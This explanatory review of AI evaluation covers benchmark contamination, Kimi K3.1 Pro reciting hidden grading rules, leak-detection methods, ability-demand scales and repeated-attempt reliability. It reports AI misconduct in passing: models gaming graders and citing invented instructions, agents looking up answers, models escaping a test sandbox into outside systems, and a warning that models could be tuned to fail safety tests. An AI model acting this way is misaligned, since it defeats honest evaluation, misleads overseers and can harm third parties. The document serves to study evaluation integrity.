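Anti-Hack score = correct answers on items that did not leak / all items in the test

ERNIE solved all 164 HumanEval problems in an ordinary run, but it had leaked 158 of them. Only six of its correct answers still count, which cuts its score from 100% to 3.66%. Its average over the 20 benchmarks drops from 85.2% to 68.6%, moving it from first place to last. MiMo loses 5.0 points on average, DeepSeek 1.5 and Hy3 1.3. About a third of the loss for DeepSeek and Hy3 comes from WinoGrande, where the matches are weak evidence of memorisation.

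The Anti-Hack score can badly understate a model's skill, because the model might be able to solve a leaked problem even without the leak. HumanEval+ has the same 164 questions as HumanEval, but stricter software tests and its own reference solutions. ERNIE could recite nearly all of the questions, but could also recite the HumanEval+ solutions for only 6.1% of them. It therefore kept credit for its correct answers to the rest and got an Anti-Hack score of 78.66%, compared with 3.66% on HumanEval. Because the questions are the same, the two scores cannot both be good measures of the model's ability.

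Leaving out the leaked items is fairer. The published scores are detailed enough to calculate ERNIE's accuracy on leaked and other items separately.

| Benchmark | ERNIE on leaked items | ERNIE on the other items | The other three models on the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 99% | 97% | 88–96% |
| GSM8K | 92% | 86–87% | 72–85% |
| GPQA-Main | 76% | 50% | 48–51% |

On GPQA, ERNIE no longer leads the other models once the leaked questions are removed. Its scores on the leaked questions and the remaining ones differ by 26 points, with a margin of error of about 9 points, so chance does not explain the difference. The leaked questions might have been easier, though. None of the other models leaked any of them, so comparing those models' accuracy on the same two groups would show whether the leaked questions were easier.

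On the other two benchmarks, ERNIE did almost as well on the items that had not leaked as on those that had. Either it could solve such questions anyway, or it had memorised some of the unleaked items without reciting them. When leaked items are excluded from all 20 benchmarks, ERNIE averages about 84%, still about 4 points ahead of MiMo. The reversal in the ranking therefore depends on counting every leaked item as a failure. ERNIE's unaided average could well be below 84%, but we can't tell from these data by how much.

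Researchers often test new training methods on open base models. If the model can already recite GSM8K, a new method might appear to teach mathematics when it only makes the model better at retrieving the answers.

### Hidden grading rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Tests can also leak into a model during post-training. Terminal-Bench 4.0 checks an agent's work with hidden tests. In early November 2026, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, often presented rules from the hidden tests as if they were in its instructions. Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment and reported that this happened in 23.3% of K3.1 Pro's attempts and in none of the earlier Kimi K3's. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task file to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 Pro kept applying the old rule.

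In the repeat, each model tried each task once. A model judge looked for hidden rules that were not in the instructions or in anything the agent had read while working.

| Setting | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| While solving the task | 9 of 63 tasks (14.3%) | 1 of 63 (1.6%) |
| When made to list its instructions | 34 of 66 tasks (51.5%) | 6 of 66 (9.1%) |

For the second row, the researchers wrote the start of the model's reasoning and let it continue with a list of the instructions it had received. One task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale but gave no vocal ranges. K3.1 Pro's list included all four ranges that the hidden test checks.

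The first row is better evidence, because asking a model to list its instructions invites it to fill in plausible ones. The row covers only ten cases, but if the two models were equally likely to do this, a split as uneven as nine to one would occur only about 2% of the time. In one case, K3.1 Pro was calculating the radioactivity of a food sample and rejected a further correction on the grounds that its instructions prohibited it. The instructions contained no such rule, and the hidden test accepted the figure without the correction.

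Some of these rules could be guesses. Textbooks on harmony give standard ranges for each voice, and a model trained on many graded tasks may get good at predicting what a grader will check. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that Kimi K3 constantly referred to a "grader" in biology tasks, even when there wasn't one, and spent much of its reasoning on what the test writer wanted. But despite this habit, K3 stated hidden rules far less often than K3.1 Pro. Guessing also doesn't easily explain why K3.1 Pro kept to an old rule after the task file contradicted it.

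The most likely source is the training between the two versions. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) describes the newer model as built on the same base but trained with much more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. If that training included Terminal-Bench tasks or close copies, the model could have learned the hidden rules from the rewards, without reading the test files. Nobody outside Moonshot can check this without the training data.

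### Other ways to look for leaks

Most methods need less access than the continuation test or work on more kinds of model, but they give weaker evidence.

| Method | What the tester needs | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | The training data | Stock phrases and widely quoted passages | Paraphrased or translated questions |
| Unusually low loss | The probability of each token | Text that is easy to predict | Answers learned from a differently worded copy |
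| Question completion | The model's output | Missing text that a good guesser could supply | Questions the model knows but cannot recite |
| Score shift after a test's release | Scores for many models | Newer models that are better at that kind of task | A leak in only a few models |

The usual contamination filter searches the training data for runs of words that also occur in the test. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter model reached GPT-4's level after training on rephrased test questions that got past such filters. Developers can look for similar text instead of exact copies. The decontamination step in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) uses similarity scores to pick out suspicious pairs of training and test tasks. A language model then reads both descriptions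 in full and labels the training task clean, contaminated or uncertain. This should catch many paraphrases, but the language model never checks pairs that the similarity search misses.

A low loss on a test question can be a sign that the model has memorised it. Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the average of −ln p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each one. If every token had a probability of 50%, the loss would be 0.69, and at 90% it would be 0.11. Memorised text usually has a low loss, but so does a formulaic question that wasn't in the training data. The tester therefore needs a comparison, such as the loss on new questions of the same kind. Even then, the link between low loss and memorisation can be modest, as it was in the GSM1k study.

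**Question completion.** The tester gives the model part of a test item and asks for the rest. A model may be able to guess the rest from the part it sees, so some testers hide a wrong answer option instead, because the question doesn't determine that option's exact wording. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*. All three models guessed hidden options much more often on existing finance and machine-learning tests than on new questions written for the study.

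The models sometimes guessed right on the new questions too. Islam and colleagues suspect that some sets of options follow a pattern. If the first three are 10, 20 and 30, then 40 is a good guess for the fourth. A success rate above zero therefore doesn't prove a leak. Older tests might also have more predictable options.

A low rate is also hard to interpret. *DVBench* (2026), a benchmark on checking chip designs, masked 120 passages in its task descriptions and asked four models to restore them. The models rarely succeeded, which the paper takes as a sign of low contamination risk. But an answer counted only if it matched the original exactly, including capital letters. A model that remembered what a passage required, but not its wording, would have appeared uncontaminated.

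**Score shifts.** If a test leaks after its release, models that come out later should do better on it than their other results predict. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, looked for this in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition from February of that year. They used scores on the older MATH-500 as the predictor and fitted:

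logit(AIME score) = α + β × logit(MATH-500 score) + γ × (1 if released after the exam, otherwise 0)

The logit of a score p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The inflation in a model's score, measured on this scale, is γ. If γ were 0.5, a model that should have scored 60% would score 71%. Across 90 models the estimate of γ was positive, but an estimate at least that large would occur about 15% of the time if there were no real effect. Zhang, Jin and colleagues conclude that there is no clear sign of inflation, though they cannot rule out a modest amount.

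This method needs nothing from the developers, but it detects only an average effect across models, so it could miss a few heavily contaminated ones among 90. A model released shortly after the exam may also have finished training before it, which would weaken any effect.

### Degrees of "never seen"

A new question can still be partly familiar to a model. Angulo and colleagues classify contamination by the defence it gets past. In four of their five types, the model acquired the knowledge during training.

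| What the model may know | Example | Defence that fails | Defence that can work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item itself | A public test in the training data | Deleting exact copies | Keeping the test private |
| The item's source | Published case reports behind a private genetics test | Keeping the test private | Checking the sources, or asking questions that combine several |
| A later event | The gene that researchers have since linked to a disease | Writing a new question from old evidence | Asking about matters still unsettled when the training data ends |
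| The pattern | A new word problem built like thousands of others | Using questions newer than the training data | Changing names, numbers or other details and reporting both scores |

The second row matters most in medicine, law and security, where experts usually write questions from published material. A model can answer the genetics test in the example by remembering the case report, even though nobody has leaked the test. Whether that is a fault depends on what the score is meant to measure. A model that remembers case reports may be useful to a doctor, but its score is poor evidence that it could work out the cause of a new patient's illness.

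In the fifth type, the model finds the answer during the test. Some coding agents did this by looking up real fixes in a project's version history. Cleaning the training data cannot prevent this, and neither can writing new questions if the agent can reach the answers. Cutting off network access usually helps, but in July 2026 models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and into other organisations' systems. Angulo and colleagues argue that testers should report on this risk for each run, because a benchmark's makers cannot guarantee how other people will run it.

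Few publications report nearly this much. Two outside reviewers applied the scheme to 38 documents: developers' reports, benchmark papers and independent evaluations. Only 5% fully described their controls against direct leaks, and none addressed all five types. The reviewers often disagreed about whether the fifth type applied to a document, so that category needs clearer rules. Angulo and colleagues propose a short disclosure form where "unknown" is an acceptable answer, since outside testers usually cannot inspect a commercial model's training data.

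### Making questions that are new to the model

Keeping questions private is the simplest defence, but testing a commercial model normally means sending the questions to the company that runs it. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), which tested models on invented language rules, reports that ChatGPT seemed to recall fragments of at least one rule weeks after a pilot. The rule may not have entered the training data, since ChatGPT can carry information between one user's conversations, but either way it was no longer new to the system being tested.

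A second approach is to generate new questions faster than old ones leak. Islam and colleagues built FLAME, a system that writes multiple-choice questions from textbooks that an expert has chosen. Gemini 3.1 Pro plans a chain of reasoning steps using ideas from a chapter, then writes a question whose solution follows those steps. Claude Opus 4.6 checks the steps and the options, and sends faulty questions back for repair. The system leaves out the textbooks' own exercises to avoid copying them.

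FLAME produced 1,854 questions on machine learning and finance for $515. Experts found wrong answers in 3 of 100 randomly chosen machine-learning questions and in none of 102 finance questions. At that price, testers could replace the whole set whenever they suspected a leak. But the questions are drawn from textbooks, and models have very likely trained on some of these or on material that covers the same ideas. That is acceptable in a test of whether a model knows finance and can apply it, but the questions don't test how it copes with unfamiliar ideas. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the 12 models tested, and each may have had an advantage on questions it had helped to write.

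Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to make the knowledge itself new. Their benchmark, CL-bench, has 1,899 tasks based on 500 documents, and the model receives the relevant document in the prompt. Experts used three methods to write them:

- They invented material, such as the complete legal system of a fictional country, with past cases for the model to apply.
- They altered real material, for example by changing a historical event or a scientific definition.
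- They used obscure or very recent material, such as the manual for a new product.

To check that models could not solve the tasks from memory, Dou and colleagues removed the documents and ran the tasks again. The success rate fell below 1%. With the documents, ten leading models of the time had solved 17.2% of them on average. Altering facts in the documents provides another check, because a model that relies on its training will give the real answer instead of the one in the document.

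The third method is the weakest, since a manual that was obscure or new when the experts chose it may be in the next model's training data. The invented documents have a similar problem now that CL-bench is public, because developers who train on them could teach a model the fictional country's laws. Testers could detect this by repeating the check without documents on each new model, since a model that had memorised the laws could start solving tasks without reading them. The check would not reveal whether a model had been trained on thousands of other invented legal systems, but such a model would still have to read the new laws and apply them correctly, which is the skill CL-bench is meant to measure.

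## Rating tasks by what they demand: ability profiles

Even a clean test with a fair grader gives only an average score. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A user can't tell from that figure whether the model will solve a particular AIME problem, and can tell even less about a question in law or chemistry.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, try to fill this gap by rating questions and models on the same scales. A demand level is a rating of how much of one ability a question requires. An ability profile is a model's estimated level on each ability. If a question requires more of some ability than the model has, the model will probably fail. The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. An earlier version (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) has the same title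 and describes the same experiments.

### Rating a question

Of the 18 scales, 11 cover abilities such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and working out what other people think. Five cover knowledge of the natural, applied, formal and social sciences and of everyday facts. The remaining two, atypicality and volume, measure how unusual a question is and how long it takes. Ten easy additions, marked right only if every sum is right, are harder than one because of their volume, though they take no more skill with numbers.

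Each scale has a rubric that describes the levels from 0 to 5+, with three example questions per level. For knowledge, the levels roughly follow schooling:

| Level | Knowledge required | People who could answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Everyone |
| 1 | Elementary school | Nearly everyone |
| 2 | Middle school | About 1 in 10 |
| 3 | High school | About 1 in 100 |
| 4 | Undergraduate | About 1 in 1,000 |
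| 5+ | Graduate | About 1 in 10,000 or fewer |

The last column is a rule of thumb that Zhou and colleagues applied to every scale, so that level 4 in logic would be about as demanding as level 4 in chemistry. The proportions guided how they wrote the rubrics and were not measured by giving the questions to a sample of the public.

In one question in the set, a picture 4 cm wide and 6 cm long is enlarged in proportion until it is 10 cm wide, and the model must pick the new length (15 cm) from ten options. Both the human raters and GPT-4o rated the question at level 2 for knowledge of formal sciences, which include mathematics, and no higher on any other demand. The question also gets a 19th number, unguessability, which is the chance that a random guess is wrong (90% with ten options).

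A question about a 58-year-old man has a very different profile. It demands level 5 in applied sciences (which include medicine), level 4 in natural sciences and level 3 in logical reasoning, but no spatial reasoning or understanding of other minds.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions on all 18 scales, for a total of 289,944 ratings. The questions came from 63 tasks in 20 public benchmarks, most of them from papers at 2024 conferences. Zhou and colleagues chose benchmarks on which models at GPT-4's level scored below 75%, so that easy questions would not dominate.

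### Reading an ability from a curve

The researchers then run a model on all the questions and plot its success rate against the demand level, one scale at a time. A model could fail a question with a low demand on one scale because of a high demand on another. To limit this, they exclude from each scale's curve any question with a higher demand on another scale. For example, the question about the 58-year-old man is rated level 2 for identifying relevant information, but they exclude it from that curve because a model that fails it is more likely to lack the medical knowledge.

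They then fit a logistic curve:

probability of success = 1/(1 + e^(k(d − a)))

Here d is the demand level, k is the steepness of the curve, and a is the model's ability, the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. In practice, ability is calculated as the area under the curve, which is nearly equal to a for capable models and cannot be negative. For Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, 3,785 questions remained on the natural sciences scale. It answered 62% of them correctly, and its ability was 4.3.

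Suppose k is 1, a value chosen here for illustration. With an ability of 4.3, the model would have a 79% chance of answering a level 3 question correctly, 57% at level 4 and 33% at level 5. An ability of 4.3 therefore doesn't guarantee reliability at level 4.

A model's ability should not depend on how many hard questions a test includes. If the testers copied the 699 level-5 questions 500 times, Llama's average would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and therefore its ability, would stay the same. Adding another model to the study wouldn't change its ability either.

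Ability estimates are least reliable for the strongest models. When a model still answers most level-5 questions correctly, the data don't show where its curve crosses 50%. Zhou and colleagues therefore assume that success falls to zero at an imaginary level 20, and they give that point half the weight in the fit. This is how some models get abilities above 5. Such a figure shows that the model is near or past the top of the scale, but its exact value depends heavily on the assumption.

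### Predicting success on a new question

A question makes several demands at once, so a prediction has to combine them. The researchers give a simplified example of a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail because the second demand is two levels above its corresponding ability.

A simple formula overestimates the chance of success here. With k at 1, the four separate chances of success are 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. Their ordinary average is 67%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the four and takes the fourth root, gives more weight to the lowest chance but still comes to 52%. Zhou and colleagues tested formulas of this kind on the full set of scales and found that the formulas ranked questions fairly well but gave poor probabilities.

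A better way is to train an assessor on the model's record. An assessor is a separate program that predicts, without running the model, whether it will answer a question correctly. The main one in the study is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs are each question's 18 demand levels and unguessability, and it learns from which questions one model got right and wrong.

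The researchers compared it with assessors that used different information. One was a small Llama model fine-tuned on the full text of the questions. Another used the average of numerical codes for the words in a question. A third used only GPT-4o's 1-to-5 rating of the question's overall difficulty.

The table reports AUROC. If we pick at random one question that the model answered correctly and one that it got wrong, the AUROC is the probability that the assessor gave the first a higher chance of success. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The figures are averages over 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

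| What the assessor is given | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful ratings | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The full text (fine-tuned Llama) | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Average word codes | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned Llama did as well as the random forest that used the demand ratings, but it took about 300 hours on a graphics processor, while the random forest trained in four seconds on a laptop chip. The ratings did better on unfamiliar tasks. An assessor that reads the text can learn that a model does badly on questions resembling those in one benchmark, which doesn't help with a benchmark that looks different.

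The assessor's predicted success rates on new benchmarks were also more accurate, off by about 4 percentage points on average compared with 12 for the fine-tuned Llama. An organisation could use such predictions to estimate a model's score on a new set of questions or to send each question to the cheapest model likely to answer it. Relying on them for a single important answer would be unwise because, with an AUROC of 0.75, the assessor still ranks one pair in four the wrong way round.

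Predictions were worse for reasoning models. On new benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.83 for GPT-4o but 0.71 for OpenAI's o1. The set has few questions hard enough for o1 to fail regularly, so an assessor has few failures to learn from. This problem would be greater for the models of late 2026.

### What popular benchmarks measure

The ratings can also show what a benchmark demands before anyone runs a model on it. Some benchmarks demanded abilities their makers did not mention. For example, a logical reasoning test from China's civil service examination also demanded a good deal of nearly every other ability. Other benchmarks covered too narrow a range of difficulty, including three tests of reasoning about time where most questions were similarly easy.

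Zhou and colleagues then rated a dozen benchmarks that other researchers had cited as evidence that language models can or cannot reason.

| Benchmark | Demand for reasoning | What else makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (school mathematics) | Around level 1 | Very little |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Low | Very little |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | Mostly 2 to 3 | Knowledge of mathematics |
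| GPQA (graduate science) | Around 3 | Expert knowledge |
| USAMO 2025 (olympiad proofs) | Mostly 4 to 5 | Knowledge, novelty and long solutions |

On this evidence, a near-perfect score on GSM8K and a poor one on olympiad proofs don't contradict each other, because the two tests are at opposite ends of the scale. The ratings also suggest that GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, is harder than the full set mainly because it requires more knowledge. If anything, it requires slightly less reasoning, although developers often report it as a reasoning test.

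The explanation is less complete for OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems with an easy half and a hard half. A 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output scored 61.8% on the easy half and 13.3% on the hard one. According to Zhou and colleagues, the reasoning demands rise from around level 3 to around level 4, which is where this model's success falls fastest. But for a one-level rise on a single scale to cause the whole drop, the curve would need a steepness of about 2.4. At a steepness of 1, a one-level rise can lower the score by at most 24 points. Several demands probably rise together, and the ratings also show moderate increases in other abilities, atypicality and volume.

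*The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely discussed 2025 paper by Shojaee and colleagues, reported that reasoning models collapse on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi once they get large enough. These puzzles are rated at about 2 to 4 for reasoning demand, and most of the added difficulty is classed as volume. A tower of seven discs takes at least 127 moves and a tower of ten takes 1,023. A model that made each move correctly 99.9% of the time would solve the seven-disc tower 88% of the time and the ten-disc tower only 36% of the time, even though it was equally skilled at choosing a move in both. The scales define reasoning separately from the ability to keep going without a mistake, so someone who considers that ability part of reasoning could still call this a failure to reason.

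### How size and reasoning training change a profile

Six of the 15 models came from OpenAI, ranging from the base model Babbage-002 to o1. Five were Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and four were small models that DeepSeek trained on the output of R1. Overall accuracy ranged from 10% for Babbage-002 to 84% for o1.

Knowledge depended mostly on model size. The largest models had the highest levels on the knowledge scales, and the small DeepSeek models did poorly on them even when they reasoned well. In both the Llama and DeepSeek families, the largest model was only marginally better than the second-largest on nearly every scale.

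Reasoning training raised logical and quantitative ability, as expected. It also raised the ability to identify relevant information and to understand other people's beliefs and intentions, even in a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters. The finding about beliefs and intentions is based on only about 300 questions.

Another weakness of the comparison is that ordinary models could write at most 2,000 tokens per answer, while reasoning models could write up to 16,384. The lower limit may have caused some of the ordinary models' failures on long problems, so the reasoning models' training may explain only part of their gain.

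### Checking the ratings against people

Everything above depends on ratings by GPT-4o. To check them, five of the study's authors rated 900 of the questions, 50 for each scale, with three people on every question. When their ratings differed by two levels or more, they discussed the question until they agreed; otherwise, they used the majority rating.

The researchers measured agreement with an index that compares the variance of the ratings with what random choices would produce:

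agreement = 1 − (variance of the ratings / variance of random ratings)

The index is 1 for perfect agreement, and researchers usually accept anything above 0.7. It averaged 0.86 between GPT-4o and the agreed human ratings, slightly better than the 0.83 among the human raters before their discussion. Random choices among six levels have a variance of about 2.9, so an index of 0.86 still corresponds to a typical gap of roughly 0.9 levels between the two ratings. This may matter little for averages over thousands of questions, but a single rating could easily be off by one level.

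Some errors are larger. On a biology question about the results of fertilisation, the human raters put the demand for applied science at 0 and GPT-4o put it at 4, apparently because it counted biology as an applied science. None of the five human raters was independent of the project, so a check by outsiders would be more convincing.

The choice of rater made little difference to the predictions. With ratings from another large model, DeepSeek-V3, the AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.74 instead of 0.75. With ratings from the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, which agreed less well with people's, it was still 0.71. When the researchers shuffled the answer options of 200 questions and had GPT-4o rate them again, its ratings barely changed.

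GPT-4o also influenced which questions stayed in the study, and this problem is harder to dismiss. The researchers dropped questions that it labelled clearly ambiguous, subjective or wrongly answered in the key. A person checked 50 of the questions it had marked as having wrong keys, and agreed on 32%, disagreed on 6% and was unsure about the rest. The researchers also dropped a question if GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet disagreed about whether GPT-4o's answer was correct. These filters could have removed questions that GPT-4o fails for reasons the ratings don't capture, which may be why it was the most predictable of the 15 models. It was also the most predictable when DeepSeek-V3 rated the questions, but the same filters had been applied.

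### One general factor or many abilities

On a rival view, models differ mainly in general capability, so 18 numbers per model are mostly redundant. The main tool for this approach is item response theory, the method from educational testing that PromptEval adapts to templates. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the question's difficulty. The method estimates ability and difficulty from a table of many models' answers, without a rubric. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, applies a similar method to whole benchmarks and gives each model a single number.

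Factor analysis estimates how many underlying quantities are needed to explain the pattern of scores across many tests. Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 2023, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, but Ilić and Gignac found only one in 2024. Zhou and colleagues think the disagreement most likely arose because the studies tested different sets of models, and they present it as a reason to measure each model by itself.

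The choice of models can produce a strong general factor even when abilities differ. Imagine three models rated on logic and knowledge. An old model scores 2 on both, one new model scores 4 on logic and 5 on knowledge, and another new model scores 5 on logic and 4 on knowledge. The two abilities correlate at 0.79 across the three models because the old model is worse at both. A single score would clearly separate the old model from the new ones, but it couldn't help anyone choose between the new ones, even though one is better at logic and the other at knowledge.

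If there is one factor, models with the same overall score should do about equally well on any new task, but if there are many, their scores should diverge depending on what the task demands. GPT-4o scored 71% over the whole set and DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter model scored 70%. The general pattern in the profiles suggests that the DeepSeek model should do better on logic and worse on questions that require specialist knowledge. Such differences are the best evidence for several abilities, though the limit on answer length may exaggerate them.

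The prediction results support the one-factor view more than the study's emphasis suggests. On new benchmarks, predictions from GPT-4o's single difficulty rating reached an AUROC of 0.70, and predictions from all 19 numbers reached only 0.75. Six of the 19 did almost as well as the full set, though the researchers picked those six using results from all the benchmarks, which may slightly inflate that figure. The extra ratings helped more on familiar tasks, where the AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.84, but there an assessor can also use them to identify which benchmark a question comes from.

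This comparison concerns the difficulty of questions and does not directly show how many ways models differ. A more direct test would take pairs of models with equal average scores and use each method to predict which model will do better on a held-out benchmark. A single capability score always predicts a tie, so if the profiles consistently identified the better model, that would be evidence against relying on a single score.

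One number per model is enough to track progress over the years or to compare models of very different strength. For a question no model has tried, demand ratings are more useful because they need only the question's text, while standard item response theory can't estimate a question's difficulty until other models have answered it.

### Leaked questions, overlapping scales and single prompts

All 20 benchmarks were public by December 2024, and some models may have trained on their questions. A model that has memorized the answer to a level-5 question gets credit for level-5 ability. The atypicality scale is meant to help with this, but GPT-4o assigns the ratings by estimating from a question's text how likely it is to have appeared elsewhere, without access to any model's training data. A question rated highly unusual may still have leaked. The risk is greater for later models because the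 complete set of rated questions is now public too.

The scales also overlap. Most correlations between them are low or moderate, but two are above 0.8, and both involve the scale for forming concepts and abstractions. Leaving out questions that place a higher demand on another scale does not fully separate the abilities, because questions with equal demands on two scales remain. If a question demands level 4 in both logic and applied science, a failure lowers the model's curve on both scales, whichever ability was lacking. Spatial reasoning is the least reliable scale. It was the only one on which failures did not increase with demand, probably because the set has so few easy spatial questions.

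Each model answered each question once, with one prompt. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that two phrasings of a question would normally get the same ratings but could get different answers, which limits how well any assessor can do. Phrasing could also shift the measured abilities. At a steepness of 1, the curve falls by about 25 percentage points per level near its midpoint, so a template that lowered accuracy there by 5 points would lower the measured ability by about 0.2 levels. Small differences between two profiles therefore mean little without a second template. Rigid grading is less of a worry here, because model judges marked the answers and a manual check found 98 of 100 marks correct.

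The strongest model in the study, o1, dates from December 2024 and already answered 84% of the questions correctly, which left limited room to measure stronger models. Zhou and colleagues propose using a second rubric to divide the questions now rated 5+ into levels from 5 to 10+, and adding harder questions to fill those levels. Without these changes, most profiles of current models would depend heavily on the assumed point at level 20.

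### Other uses for the scales

Running a model on 16,108 questions takes a lot of compute, so a shorter set of 6,179 leaves out many questions with nearly identical ratings. The shorter set gave almost the same profiles. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to choose small subsets of other benchmarks.

The scales could also apply to jobs. Seven of the broad abilities come from a rubric that Tolan and colleagues published in 2021, based on worker surveys and occupational databases. It recorded whether a work task needed each ability, but not how much of it. Rating the same tasks from 0 to 5+ would let an employer compare a job's demands with a model's profile. But the profiles come from written questions with one correct answer, so predictions about work that involves colleagues, software or several days of effort would need testing on such work.

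The method could also be extended to propensities, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of the study's secondary authors, calls this particularly promising for AI safety, but mentions the author's likely bias. The mathematics would have to change, because it currently assumes that more ability never hurts and so uses a curve that only falls as demands rise. With a propensity such as caution, success would be highest somewhere in the middle, since a model with too little may help with something dangerous and one with too much may refuse harmless requests.

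Zhou and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer could cheat on safety tests by using the public rubrics to decide which questions a strong model should fail, giving it the believable profile of a weaker one. A developer could also use this technique legitimately, to make a model refuse questions above a chosen level in a dangerous field.

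## Success once and success every time: repeated attempts and longer tasks

An ability profile helps predict whether a model will answer a question correctly on one attempt. Users often need to know instead whether it will succeed at least once in several tries, or every time the task comes up.

### One success in k attempts and success in all k

Let p be the chance that a model succeeds on one attempt. If the attempts are independent, then over k attempts:

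chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance of success every time = p^k

Researchers usually call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k, and the chance that all k attempts succeed pass^k. If a model is right 90% of the time, its pass@8 is 1 − 0.1⁸, or nearly 100%, and its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%. For a pass^8 of 90%, the model would need to be right 98.7% of the time.

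One success among several attempts is enough when a check, such as a set of software tests or a proof checker, can identify the good attempt. Without such a check, a user with eight different answers has to guess which one to believe. Success every time matters for an agent that works unattended, such as one that issues refunds to customers.

Real attempts are not independent in the way the formulas require, because a benchmark score is an average over tasks that differ in difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on software tasks that take a skilled person 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The table compares that pattern with one where every task has a 50% success rate, and it assumes the same rate for the mixed tasks.

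| Pattern | One attempt | At least one success in 8 | Success in all 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 50% chance | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| A third always succeed, a third always fail, a third have a 50% chance | 50% | 66.5% | 33.5% |

Attempts at the same task share causes of failure, such as an ambiguous instruction, a fact the model doesn't know or a hidden test that rejects correct work. Putting an average score into the formulas ignores this, so it exaggerates both the benefit of retrying and the risk that at least one of several attempts will fail. To find out which pattern applies, testers have to run each task several times and calculate its chances before averaging.

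### Errors on questions that people find easy

Failures do less harm when people can predict where they will happen. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether people could do this for 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. The models came from OpenAI's GPT family, Meta's LLaMA family and the BLOOM family, which a community of scientists built in the open. Some were base models and others had post-training.

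The study used five kinds of task:

- adding numbers of up to 100 digits
- unscrambling anagrams of 3 to 20 letters
- naming the largest city within a given distance of another city
- answering science questions, from basic to graduate level
- transforming information, for example by turning a patient's medical history into an alphabetical list of drugs

Each kind of task had 15 phrasings that people might naturally write. To rate difficulty, the researchers asked people what they expected others to find hard. For most tasks, they then matched the answers to a simple property of the question, such as the number of carries in a sum. The difficulty score, from 0 to 100, is the percentage of people expected to fail. Unscrambling "efe" scores 18, and unscrambling a 16-letter anagram scores 97.

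Models made more errors on questions that people rated as harder, but there was almost no range of easy questions on which errors were rare. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model got even 60% of the easiest questions right. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, and showed little clear gain on easy ones.

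#### Wrong answers in place of refusals

The researchers marked each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Avoidant responses included refusals, evasions and text that didn't answer the question. Larger models with post-training gave more correct answers but also more incorrect answers, because avoidance fell sharply and almost disappeared in GPT-4.

To illustrate the pattern with made-up figures, suppose a base model gets 20% of questions right and 30% wrong, and avoids the other 50%. A later model gets 60% right and 38% wrong, and avoids 2%. The later model is far more capable, but someone who can't check its answers will also act on more mistakes. Whether it is "less reliable", the phrase in the study's title, depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

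Much of the base models' avoidance was accidental rather than cautious, since a base model may continue a question with text that isn't an answer. Such failures are at least easy to notice. More worryingly, avoidance did not generally rise with difficulty, even in the later models, so they were about as likely to answer a question they would almost certainly get wrong as an easy one.

Participants who judged the models' outputs often accepted wrong answers. They were reliable only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams, where an answer is simple to verify.

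Post-training made models steadier across the 15 phrasings. GPT-3 and the LLaMA base models could solve some easy questions only with particular phrasings. The later GPT models were much more stable, though some variation remained at every level of difficulty. A few phrasings worked better than others on hard questions and worse on easy ones, so a user who tuned a prompt on hard cases could get more errors on simple ones.

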